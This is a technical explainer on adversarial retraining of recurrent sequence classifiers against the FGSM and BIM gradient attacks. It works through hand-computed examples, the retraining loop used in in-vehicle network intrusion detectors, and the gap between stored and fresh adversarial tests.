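# Adversarial retraining of recurrent sequence classifiers against FGSM and BIM, and where it fails

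## Recurrent classifiers and the two gradient attacks

Adversarial retraining is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. Engineers slightly alter real inputs so that a trained classifier gets them wrong, attach the correct labels, and train the classifier further on these inputs together with ordinary data. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers and have since applied it to recurrent classifiers, which are neural networks that read their input one time step after another. Such networks suit network traffic, the behaviour of a running program, or the messages on a vehicle's internal network. The altered inputs often come from two attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which both use the gradient of the classifier's loss.

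### Reading a sequence and differentiating the result

An input sequence is a table of numbers with T rows, one for each time step, and D columns, one for each measurement. The network takes the rows in order. At step t it combines the current row xₜ with a vector hₜ₋₁ carried over from the step before, called the hidden state, and produces a new state:

hₜ = φ(U xₜ + W hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here φ is a squashing function, commonly the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), and U, W and b are weights set during training. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can handle sequences of different lengths. After the last row, an output layer turns the final state into one raw score per class (a logit), and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Some designs score the average of the states from all steps instead.

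Most recurrent classifiers in use are more complex than this. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply what enters, stays in and leaves the cell. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) also uses gates but has a simpler design. The whole computation is still differentiable with gates, so gradient attacks can still be applied.

During training, the gradient of the loss tells the engineer how to change the weights. An attacker holds the weights still and differentiates with respect to the input instead. The loop in a recurrent network is an obstacle at first sight, because the chain rule does not apply directly to a computation that feeds back into itself. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed it by unfolding the network: they wrote out the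 T steps as T successive layers that happen to share their weights. The result has no cycles, and the chain rule then runs backwards through it, a procedure known as backpropagation through time. For a classifier that scores only the final state, with L for the loss, it goes

∂L/∂hₜ = (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂hₜ₊₁

∂L/∂xₜ = (∂hₜ/∂xₜ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂hₜ

The first line carries the gradient from each state to the one before it, starting at the end of the sequence. The second line carries it from each state to the input at that step. One backward pass therefore yields T × D numbers, one for every measurement at every time step, and each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that measurement increases. The gradient for an early time step goes through many multiplications and may become very small (the vanishing gradient problem).

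### Adversarial examples, budgets and accuracy

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish between targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, and untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class. The two goals are the same for a detector with only two classes, hostile and benign.

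Defining "slightly" requires a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner list the three in common use. The L0 norm counts how many values changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single value. FGSM and BIM use the max norm. The attacker gets a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), and may move any number of the T × D values up or down by at most ε each.

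The meaning of a budget also depends on the scale of the data. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses pixel values from 0 to 255, so its ε of 16 corresponds to about 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale that Carlini and Wagner used. In a sequence classifier, ε applies to the features after preprocessing. A budget of 0.1 on a feature scaled from 0 to 1 is a tenth of its range, which may be a negligible change for one measurement and a large one for another.

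*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers on time-series classifiers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. FGSM and BIM in their plain form require white-box access, but an attacker who starts without it may still be able to use them. Carlini and Wagner point to earlier work in which attackers could only query the target model, so they trained a substitute, attacked it and carried the results over to the original. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, suggests a cruder method, using malware on the victim's machine to turn gradient computation back on.

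Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unchanged inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs changed by a particular attack at a particular budget, and it means little unless both are stated. It is also only an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack at that budget. Carlini and Wagner stress that an attack that often fails may be weak, and that a better one may find adversarial examples the first one missed.

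### FGSM and BIM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM for image networks. The formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, y the true class, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, which is high when the network assigns the true class a low probability. The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each component: +1 where the gradient is positive, −1 where it is negative and 0 where it is exactly zero. For a recurrent classifier x is the whole table, and every entry with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε.

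The sign comes from a linear approximation of the loss. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of the products δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the i-th component of the gradient. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and the predicted rise is then ε times the sum of the absolute gradient components. A component with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because the max norm limits each component separately.

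Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why small changes do so much harm. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by up to ε · m · n, so the possible shift grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. A sequence of 10 steps with 40 features each has 400 inputs, and at ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5 the shift is 2, enough to overturn most decisions. They named LSTMs among the networks deliberately designed to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. The calculation is only suggestive for a recurrent classifier, since its early steps may affect the output much less than its late ones.

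A single step trusts the gradient at the starting point all the way to the edge of the budget. BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2016, checks it again as it goes:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

The index k counts the iterations, α is a step size smaller than ε, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point. The clip function moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit, and any value outside the valid range of the data back into it. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one pixel level and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25 ε iterations, or 20 for ε = 16. They chose that number by rule of thumb, so that the altered image could reach the ε limit without too much computation. On a recurrent classifier, each iteration requires a forward and a backward pass through all T steps, while FGSM requires only one of each for the whole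 attack.

Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM and BIM on the image classifier Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, the limit on how much each pixel may change. Raising ε had little further effect until it reached 32, when ordinary noise began to destroy the picture. BIM produced better adversarial images for ε below 48, with finer changes that left the content recognisable. Neither method guarantees an error on any given input.

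### A two-step network worked by hand

Take a recurrent classifier with a single hidden unit, which reads two numbers:

hₜ = tanh(xₜ + 0.5 hₜ₋₁), with h₀ = 0

The output score is s = 2h₂ − 0.3, and the classifier predicts the positive class when s is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.2), whose true class is positive, h₁ = tanh(0.3) ≈ 0.291 and h₂ = tanh(0.2 + 0.146) ≈ 0.333. The score is about 0.365, so the classifier is correct.

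The backward pass computes how the loss changes with each input. The derivative of tanh is one minus its square, so the score rises with x₂ at a rate of 2(1 − h₂²) ≈ 1.779. The gradient for x₁ also passes through the recurrent weight 0.5 and the first tanh, which gives 1.779 × 0.5 × (1 − h₁²) ≈ 0.814. The true class is positive, so the loss rises as the score falls. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), both components of the loss gradient are negative, about −0.334 for x₁ and −0.729 for x₂.

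With ε = 0.2, FGSM subtracts 0.2 from each value, giving (0.1, 0.0). The hidden states become h₁ ≈ 0.100 and h₂ ≈ 0.050, the score falls to about −0.200, and the class flips. The linear approximation predicted a score of −0.154. The actual drop is larger because the attack moves the hidden states toward zero, where tanh is steeper. The perturbation measures 0.2 in the max norm, about 0.283 in L2 and 2 in L0.

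BIM with a step size of 0.05 covers the same ground in four steps.

| Step | Input | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.291 | 0.333 | 0.365 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.15) | 0.245 | 0.266 | 0.232 |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.092 |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.05) | 0.149 | 0.124 | −0.052 |
| 4 | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.100 | 0.050 | −0.200 |

Clipping would undo a fifth step, and BIM ends at the same point as FGSM. The score's two derivatives are 2(1 − h₂²) and (1 − h₂²)(1 − h₁²), and both are positive for every possible input because tanh never reaches 1 or −1. Every BIM step therefore goes in the same direction, and the lowest score in the permitted square is at the corner that FGSM reaches in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues noted the same of logistic regression, where FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly. The error rate of their logistic model for telling handwritten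 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

The argument also holds for larger networks. BIM can do better than FGSM only if at least one gradient sign changes within the perturbation budget. Otherwise, BIM with enough steps ends at the same point as FGSM after many times the computation.

Gates can make the gradient change sign as an input changes. Suppose one value x enters an LSTM-like cell that multiplies a gate, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), by a candidate value, tanh(x), and the score is 10 · σ(x) · tanh(x) + 2. At x = −0.5 the score is 0.255 and the class is positive. Lowering x makes the candidate more negative, which lowers the score, but it also closes the gate, and below about −0.88 the gate has the larger effect and the score rises again. With ε = 0.8, FGSM moves x to −1.3, where the score is 0.154 and the class is still positive. BIM with steps of 0.1 lowers x to −0.9, where the gradient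 has changed sign, and then alternates between −0.8 and −0.9. The score is negative at both points, so the attack succeeds. FGSM with ε = 0.4 would also have succeeded, because it would have moved x to −0.9.

### PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient more thoroughly. It runs BIM from a random starting point within the budget, often with many restarts so that the result does not depend on one poor run. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated PGD as the natural way to search for the highest loss within the budget, and restarts on their image networks repeatedly reached nearly the same loss.

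DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) has no fixed budget. It approximates the boundary between classes as flat, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the class changes. The resulting change is usually very small in the L2 norm. On the two-step network, one step is enough to move the input to about (0.222, 0.030), where the score is −0.022. This step covers a distance of 0.187, compared with 0.283 for FGSM.

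The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change to the input plus a constant c times a penalty that stays positive until the target class has the highest logit. A search over c finds the smallest value at which the attack succeeds.

Testers measure a classifier's accuracy under FGSM, BIM and PGD at a fixed perturbation budget. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for a small change that causes a misclassification, and the result is the size of that change. A success rate for either of these two attacks therefore means little unless the tester also reports how large the changes were.

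### From images to sequences

All five attacks came out of work on image classifiers. Papernot and colleagues were the first to transfer one to recurrent networks, in 2016, a few months before BIM appeared. They argued that FGSM works unchanged as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous, but their experiments used a different attack, based on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Their main target was an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Because words are discrete, the attack replaced whole words instead of making small numerical changes. It changed about 9 words in an average review of 71 and made the network misclassify all 2,000 training reviews. A second, small network took continuous inputs but produced sequences as output, and they showed an example of an attack on it but left measurements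 to later work. Their paper therefore derives FGSM for recurrent classifiers of continuous data but does not test it.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, credit Mode and Hoque with extending FGSM and BIM to LSTM and GRU networks, but those networks were forecasters, which use squared error rather than a classification loss. Kocal and colleagues attack 14 classification architectures, including LSTMs, GRUs and their hybrids with convolutional networks, using FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and four other methods. They also cite Galib and colleagues, who found recurrent networks highly susceptible to such attacks in time-series regression and classification.

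## How the retraining loop is built

A single round of adversarial retraining still leaves the network open to attack, because an attacker can compute new gradients from the updated weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) describes one such round on a feed-forward malware classifier and adds that engineers should ideally repeat the process, generating new adversarial samples for each newly trained network.

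The main example of a repeated loop on a recurrent classifier comes from vehicle security. A car's electronic control units exchange messages over a Controller Area Network (CAN), which has no authentication, so an intruder with access to it can inject false readings. Li, Lin and Xiong (2020), in *An Adversarial Attack Defending System for Securing In-Vehicle Networks*, trained an LSTM to detect such injections. They decoded 20 signals, among them steering angle and engine temperature, from recordings of a Kia Soul and cut the recordings into 1,894 overlapping windows of 10 seconds. In half of the windows they falsified one second with random values. The LSTM classified 99.47% of the clean test windows correctly, but only 1.58% after FGSM and 0.53% after BIM. ("Clean" windows include those with injected data. The word means only that no gradient attack has altered them.)

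In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) applied the same loop to the same recordings, adding an early-stopping rule and a filter that keeps only hard examples.

### The steps

1. Train the classifier on clean data in the ordinary way.
2. Draw N sequences at random from the training set.
3. Attack the current classifier on these N sequences, with FGSM or BIM at a chosen budget.
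4. Give each altered sequence the label of its original and add it to a store, the adversarial repository.
5. Draw N examples at random from the whole repository and combine them with the N clean sequences from step 2. This is the mixed batch, of size 2N.
6. Continue training the classifier on the mixed batch.
7. Check accuracy on a validation set. Stop if it meets the stopping criterion, and otherwise return to step 2.

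Li and colleagues use the term "adversarial repository", and Dang and colleagues use "adversarial example repository". Both set N to 200. Li and colleagues ran 100 rounds, and accuracy settled after about 62 rounds with FGSM and 56 with BIM. Dang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs (complete passes over the mixed batch) per round but do not state how many rounds they ran.

The pseudocode published by Li and colleagues runs the loop while the training dataset is not empty, but doesn't specify whether the sequences drawn in each round are returned to it. If each round removed its 200 sequences from the 1,516 available, the loop would end after eight rounds, so 100 rounds are possible only if the sequences are returned. Some sequences are then drawn repeatedly before others are drawn at all. On average, about 24% of the training set has not been drawn after ten rounds, and about 1.4% after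 30. Li and colleagues attribute the large swings in accuracy during the early rounds to this slow coverage.

Neither listing specifies which network supplies the gradient in step 3. It is presumably the current network, since examples made against the original network throughout would miss any weakness that retraining introduces.

### The objective behind the loop

The goal of the loop is a classifier whose loss stays low even under the worst change the budget allows. As a formula:

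min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker could cause on the sequence x within the budget. The outer minimization finds the weights θ with the lowest average worst-case loss over the training data. Mądry and colleagues trained their image networks on this min-max objective, using PGD. Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a network of useful size, so every practical method replaces it with the result of an attack.

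The loop minimises a mixed loss instead:

L_mix(θ) = (1 − w) · L_clean(θ) + w · L_adv(θ)

L_clean is the average loss on the clean sequences, L_adv is the average loss on the altered ones, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) trains toy models with this loss and sets w to 0.5 to balance clean and robust accuracy. If a batch has equal numbers of clean and altered sequences, averaging the loss over the whole batch also gives w = 0.5. In the two-step network worked by hand earlier, the loss is about 0.527 on the clean input and 0.798 on its FGSM version, so the mixed loss with w = 0.5 is 0.663.

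The mixed loss would estimate the min-max objective if w were 1 and the attack always found the worst change for the current weights. In practice, the clean term pulls the weights toward ordinary accuracy, and FGSM and BIM may both miss the worst change. Most examples in the repository were also generated to maximise the loss of an earlier network, while the loop minimises the current network's loss on them.

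### Attack and budget

The attack in step 3 determines what the classifier learns to resist. Li and colleagues ran the loop separately for FGSM and for BIM. They looked for the smallest budget at which each attack nearly always succeeded on the original LSTM. For BIM this was 5, with five steps of size 1. For FGSM it was 13 according to their text but 12 according to their table.

Dang and colleagues set ε to 13 for every version of FGSM and BIM, but trained on the L2 versions, where 13 allows a much smaller change than it does under the max norm. The L2 version of FGSM follows the gradient itself instead of its sign and scales the whole change to a length of ε. Their max-norm FGSM changed about 17,200 values per window on average. Changing that many values by 13 each gives an L2 length of about 1,700, while a length of 13 spread evenly over them changes each by only 0.1. The difference shows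 in the success rates, which were 63% for the L2 version of FGSM and 99% for the max-norm version.

The units matter too. Dang and colleagues list a two-bit brake signal, which can only take values from 0 to 3. Neither paper reports rescaling the decoded signals. If the attack works on them directly, a max-norm change of 13 exceeds this signal's entire range, and the classifier would train partly on readings that no car could transmit.

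The retraining loop can fix the perturbation budget, ε, or vary it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 image networks and found that a fixed ε made them robust only to that value. They recommended drawing a new ε at random for each training example, and got their best results from values between 0 and 16 on the pixel scale, with small values more likely. Both vehicle papers list a single ε for each attack, so their classifiers may also lack robustness to other values.

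The loop also perturbs windows of both classes, because step 2 draws from the whole training set. An intruder mostly wants hostile traffic to look normal, but training on perturbed normal windows is still useful because it teaches the classifier not to raise an alarm at every small perturbation.

### The ratio of clean to adversarial examples

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library that lets users set the ratio, defined as the proportion of samples in each batch that the software replaces with adversarial versions. At a ratio of 1, the classifier trains only on adversarial examples. Dang and colleagues generated their FGSM and BIM examples with a later version of this library but kept the one-to-one mix of Li and colleagues. Neither group reports trying another ratio.

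Kurakin and colleagues did vary it on ImageNet. They used batches of 32 images and a one-step attack that pushes each image toward its least likely class.

| Adversarial images in a batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per batch produced most of the gain in accuracy under attack without lowering accuracy on clean images. Increasing the number from 16 to 32 raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. In a detector that classifies a new window every second, each extra percentage point of errors on normal traffic adds 36 false alarms an hour.

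Kurakin and colleagues also weighted adversarial images at 0.3 in the loss and clean images at 1. With 16 of each in the batch, the adversarial images contribute 0.3 × 16 / (16 + 0.3 × 16), or about 23% of the total weight, so a one-to-one batch does not always mean w = 0.5.

Other evidence from images favours a higher share of adversarial examples. *NoiLIn* (2021), a paper on training with noisy labels, compares mixed batches with purely adversarial ones on ResNet-18. Mixed batches gave higher clean accuracy but significantly lower robust accuracy, and the paper recommends using only adversarial examples where robustness is the goal. The two results may differ because Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with the same one-step attack, which the network could learn to resist from relatively few examples. Both results come from image networks, so a recurrent detector needs its own comparison.

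The ratio of clean to generated data can also drift unless it is fixed. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) added 80,000 generated images to the training set of a handwritten-digit classifier in every round. After 30 rounds, that makes 2.4 million generated images alongside the 60,000 originals from the MNIST digit dataset, so clean data is about 2% of the total. Drawing N examples of each kind, as Li and colleagues do, keeps the ratio constant however large the repository becomes.

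### Continuing from the old weights or starting again

Dang and colleagues start the loop from the weights of the clean-trained LSTM and update them in every round, rather than training a new network from random weights each time. Li and colleagues needed about 83 seconds to train their LSTM on the full training set, so training 100 new networks would take about 2.3 hours even without adversarial examples. Each new network would also need the full training set, because 200 clean windows are too few to learn the task from scratch.

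Continuing from old weights may leave the network too close to the solution it learned on clean data. Kurakin and colleagues tested something close to this when they trained image networks on clean data alone for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 of roughly 150,000 iterations. The delay changed final clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. Longer delays reduced accuracy against large perturbations by up to 4 points, while the effect of the shortest delay was not statistically significant. Starting on clean data therefore does limited harm if plenty of adversarial training follows.

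The small mixed batch is a more immediate concern in the vehicle loop. The LSTM trains for thirty epochs on the same 400 windows, so it can fit them closely, and the next round then shifts that fit toward another 400. A larger N or fewer epochs per round would reduce this effect.

### The repository and how it ages

Each round adds N examples to the repository, and step 5 draws from all of them with equal probability. After five rounds with N = 200, the repository holds 1,000 examples, 200 of them from the latest round. A draw of 200 therefore contains about 40 examples made against the latest model, which is one fifth of the adversarial half of the batch and one tenth of the whole batch. After r rounds, the newest examples make up about 1/r of the adversarial half. By round 62, when accuracy under FGSM settled in Li and colleagues' experiment, about three of the 200 adversarial examples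 are new.

The loop also uses examples from later rounds much less than those from earlier ones. An example from round 1 is certain to be in that round's batch, has a one in two chance of being in the next, then one in three, and so on, so it appears about 5.2 times on average over 100 rounds. An example from round 50 appears 0.7 times on average, and one from round 100 has a 1% chance of appearing. The attack takes the same amount of computation in every round, so late in the loop most of that computation produces examples that the classifier never trains on.

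How much this matters depends on how much retraining changes the gradient. A max-norm FGSM example depends on the weights only through the signs of the gradient components, so if retraining flips none of them, the stored example is identical to a new one. For example, suppose retraining raises the offset in the two-step network's score from −0.3 to 0. The stored example (0.1, 0.0) now scores about 0.10, so the network classifies it correctly. A new FGSM attack at the same budget produces the same point, so it also fails. In an LSTM with thousands of inputs and gates, retraining will probably flip many signs, and a stored example may then fail while a new one still succeeds.

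Parallel computing can add to the delay. A diagram in *Secure machine learning against adversarial samples at test time* shows a version for images in which several processors continuously generate adversarial examples during retraining and switch to a new model when one becomes available. This keeps the hardware busy, but some examples are out of date by the time they enter the training data.

Keeping old examples can still help, because a network may otherwise lose its resistance to earlier attacks, an effect known as forgetting. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) reports this in image networks trained on gradually stronger attacks, and counters it by building each batch from equal numbers of examples of every strength used so far. A repository of old examples does something similar for attacks on earlier versions of the model.

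As a compromise, engineers could fill 100 of the 200 adversarial places with examples from the latest round and the other 100 with examples from older rounds. This would require no extra attacks, and new examples would make up half of the adversarial data in round 62 as well as in round 5.

### Keeping only hard examples

Dang and colleagues add an altered window to the repository only if the classifier's confidence in the correct label is below 0.5. They reason that the classifier already handles examples with higher confidence. With two classes, a confidence below 0.5 means that the classifier chooses the wrong label, so the filter keeps exactly the attacks that succeeded. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would also keep attacks that failed but left the classifier's confidence below that level.

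With the filter, about 126 of the first 200 windows would enter the repository if the L2 version of FGSM kept its 63% success rate on the original LSTM. Step 5 requires 200 examples, so the first draw must repeat some or fall short. Later rounds add fewer because fewer attacks succeed against the retrained classifier. If five rounds added 126, 60, 30, 10 and 4 examples, the latest round would supply under 2% of the repository, compared with 20% without the filter. The repository would hold harder examples, but they would also be older on average.

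The classifier scores each window only once, when the loop creates it. An example that fooled the model in round 1 stays in the repository at full weight even if every later model classifies it correctly. Rescoring the repository in each round would fix this and take one forward pass per stored example, with no new attacks. In the published tests, the filter made the largest difference under DeepFool, which was not used in training.

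### When to stop

Li and colleagues mention a stopping criterion without defining it, and they report all 100 rounds. To save computation, Dang and colleagues use robust accuracy under FGSM on the validation set to decide when to stop. Attacking the 189 validation windows with FGSM takes 189 forward and backward passes, whereas BIM with 20 steps takes 3,780.

Validating with FGSM takes less computation than validating with BIM, but it can mislead when the loop trains on BIM, since accuracy under FGSM may level off while accuracy under BIM is still changing. Kurakin and colleagues advise against using FGSM to measure robustness for another reason. Their FGSM-trained image network scored 83.2% on FGSM images at ε = 16 but only 74.9% on clean ones, because it had learned to recognise traces that the attack leaves behind. A validation score inflated in this way could end the loop too early.

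### What the loop costs

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through each sequence. An attack with K gradient steps adds K more forward and backward passes per sequence, so FGSM adds one of each and Dang and colleagues' BIM adds 20 of each.

The forward and backward passes are slow in a recurrent network because each time step needs the result of the one before. The max-norm BIM of Dang and colleagues changed about 17,950 values per window on average, so with 20 signals, a window must have at least 898 time steps. For a window of that length, twenty forward and twenty backward passes take about 36,000 sequential calculations per example. Processing many windows in parallel produces more examples in the same time but does not shorten this sequence.

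The repository saves computation because the loop makes each adversarial example once and can reuse it for many epochs. In Dang and colleagues' setup, each round trains for 30 epochs on 400 windows, which takes 12,000 forward-and-backward passes. The table adds the computation for the attacks, first when 200 examples are made once per round and then when those 200 are remade in every epoch.

| Attack | Passes per round, examples made once | Passes per round, new examples every epoch |
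|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12,200 | 18,000 |
| BIM, 20 steps | 16,000 | 132,000 |

New examples raise the cost by about half with FGSM and make it more than eight times as high with BIM.

Measured attack times can be longer than expected from these counts. Li and colleagues took 9.24 seconds to attack their 189 test windows with FGSM and 37.35 seconds with five-step BIM. FGSM therefore took about 49 milliseconds per window, while clean training, with the same number of passes, took only about 1.1 milliseconds per window per epoch, probably because the attack software processed windows singly or in small groups. At the measured speeds, making 200 examples in each of 100 rounds takes about 16 minutes with FGSM and 66 minutes with BIM. Both vehicle papers state that their systems could update the model every two minutes, but this figure is based on clean training time. A complete run of the loop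 would take much longer on the same hardware.

### New examples for every batch, and reusing old ones

Much work on image networks does not use the repository. For each training step, Kurakin and colleagues took 32 images and replaced 16 of them with adversarial versions made against the current weights. They made new ones for the next step, so the examples were never out of date. With a one-step attack, a training step takes 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one, and with 20 attack steps it takes 11 times as much. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative examples took a lot of computation to make, and they got no benefit from training on them. Later work on images did benefit from it. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with ten-step PGD gave ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 45.83% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, under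 AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Ordinary training gave 0%.

The same paper tests whether old examples still help when new ones are always available. Its starting point is a small network that separates two classes of points in a plane. After epoch 116 of adversarial training, the boundary between the classes fitted the examples from that epoch but misclassified more of those from epoch 115. Mahdi and colleagues therefore stored each epoch's examples and used them again in the next, through an extra term in the loss:

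β′ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x″) ) · (1 − p(y | x″))

Here x is the clean input, x″ its stored adversarial version, f the network's predicted probabilities and β′ a fixed weight. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two predictions differ. The last factor is large when the current network gives the correct class y a low probability on x″. This factor serves the same purpose as the threshold of Dang and colleagues, but it changes gradually and is recomputed each time the network trains on the example. A stored example therefore loses weight once the network has learned it.

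Mahdi and colleagues added the term to TRADES, an established method that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and newly attacked inputs. Robust accuracy rose from 48.84% to 49.79% on CIFAR-10, from 21.98% to 24.24% on CIFAR-100, and from 49.65% to 51.58% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Clean accuracy improved on both CIFAR datasets and fell by 0.4 points on SVHN. Reusing stored examples requires no new attacks, but the network still has to process them in training.

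These experiments used ResNet-18 image networks and the small toy network, but no recurrent classifiers. They also added stored examples to a full supply of new ones, whereas the vehicle loop's repository mostly replaces new examples with old ones. The results support keeping some old examples, but not filling 98% of a batch's adversarial half with them. Storing examples from one previous epoch worked better than storing them from several, which suggests that an unlimited repository may keep far more examples than are useful.

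## Tests on FGSM and BIM examples, stored and fresh

When the retraining loop ends there are two classifiers, the original f and the retrained f′. A tester who wants to know whether f′ resists FGSM or BIM needs altered test sequences, and can compute their gradients on either network. Stored test examples come from the gradients of f, and are often left over from the experiment that showed f to be vulnerable. Fresh test examples come from the gradients of f′. Writing δ(f, x) for the change that an attack computes on network f for the sequence x, the two scores are

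stored accuracy = share of test sequences with f′(x + δ(f, x)) = y

fresh accuracy = share of test sequences with f′(x + δ(f′, x)) = y

Stored accuracy measures whether the classifier has learned the kind of example that used to fool it, while fresh accuracy measures whether it resists the attack. An intruder with access to the retrained model will compute new gradients, so only fresh accuracy applies to that case. Stored accuracy is still of some use because it applies to an intruder who has only a stolen old copy of the model.

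The two-step network from the earlier worked example shows how far the scores can differ. Its recurrent weight was 0.5 and its offset was −0.3, and FGSM with ε = 0.2 fooled it by moving the input from (0.3, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.0). Suppose retraining changes the recurrent weight to −0.5 and the offset to +0.15.

| Input | Score, original network | Score, retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0.3, 0.2) | 0.365 | 0.259 |
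| Stored example, (0.1, 0.0) | −0.200 | 0.050 |
| Fresh example, (0.5, 0.0) | 0.154 | −0.304 |

The true class is positive, so the retrained network classifies both the clean input and the stored example correctly and would pass a test on stored examples. But its score now falls as x₁ rises, so a fresh FGSM attack raises x₁ instead of lowering it, and the network misclassifies the new example at the same budget.

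Papers often describe their adversarial test examples as "new" or "unseen", which usually means that the underlying sequences were not in the training set. This guards against memorisation, but the examples are not fresh if their perturbations were computed on the network before retraining.

A fresh test takes little computation compared with the retraining loop. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, attacking all their test windows again with both FGSM and BIM would take under a minute. The loop also provides a fresh accuracy on training data, because it attacks the current classifier in every round. This accuracy is the share of the N attacked sequences that the classifier still gets right.

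### The gap measured on image networks

The clearest side-by-side figures come from image networks rather than recurrent ones. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) attacked a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They added the altered images to the original training set, retrained each network once, and tested it on altered test images made before retraining. Then they attacked the retrained networks again. They report a "fooling ratio" for the attacks, apparently the share of images whose predicted class the attack changes.

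| Data and attack | Clean accuracy after retraining | Accuracy on stored examples | Fooling ratio before retraining | Fooling ratio, fresh attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 92.45% | 90.24% | 92.82% | 44.72% |
| TinyImageNet, FGSM | 72.3% | 69.2% | 98% | 48.13% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 92.02% | 90.13% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 92.37% | 90.80% | 100% | 99% |

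On CIFAR-10, FGSM at ε = 0.07 appears to lower the retrained network's accuracy by only about two points when tested on stored examples. A fresh attack changes nearly 45% of the network's predictions, leaving accuracy at around 55%. Retraining helped by halving the fooling ratio, but the stored test misses most of the network's remaining vulnerability to FGSM.

The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner rows may make retraining look less effective than it was, because neither attack has a fixed budget. Retraining could have forced both attacks to make larger changes to the inputs, but Thakur and colleagues do not report the size of those changes.

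They also varied the number of altered training images. Cutting it from 50,000 to 9,000 lowered accuracy on the stored CIFAR-10 examples from 90.24% to 86.1%, but raised the fooling ratio of fresh FGSM examples only from 44.72% to 47.8%. Training on more examples made against the same old network therefore added very little resistance to a fresh attack. This is a reason to repeat the attack over several rounds, as the loop in the vehicle studies does, although this experiment tested only one round.

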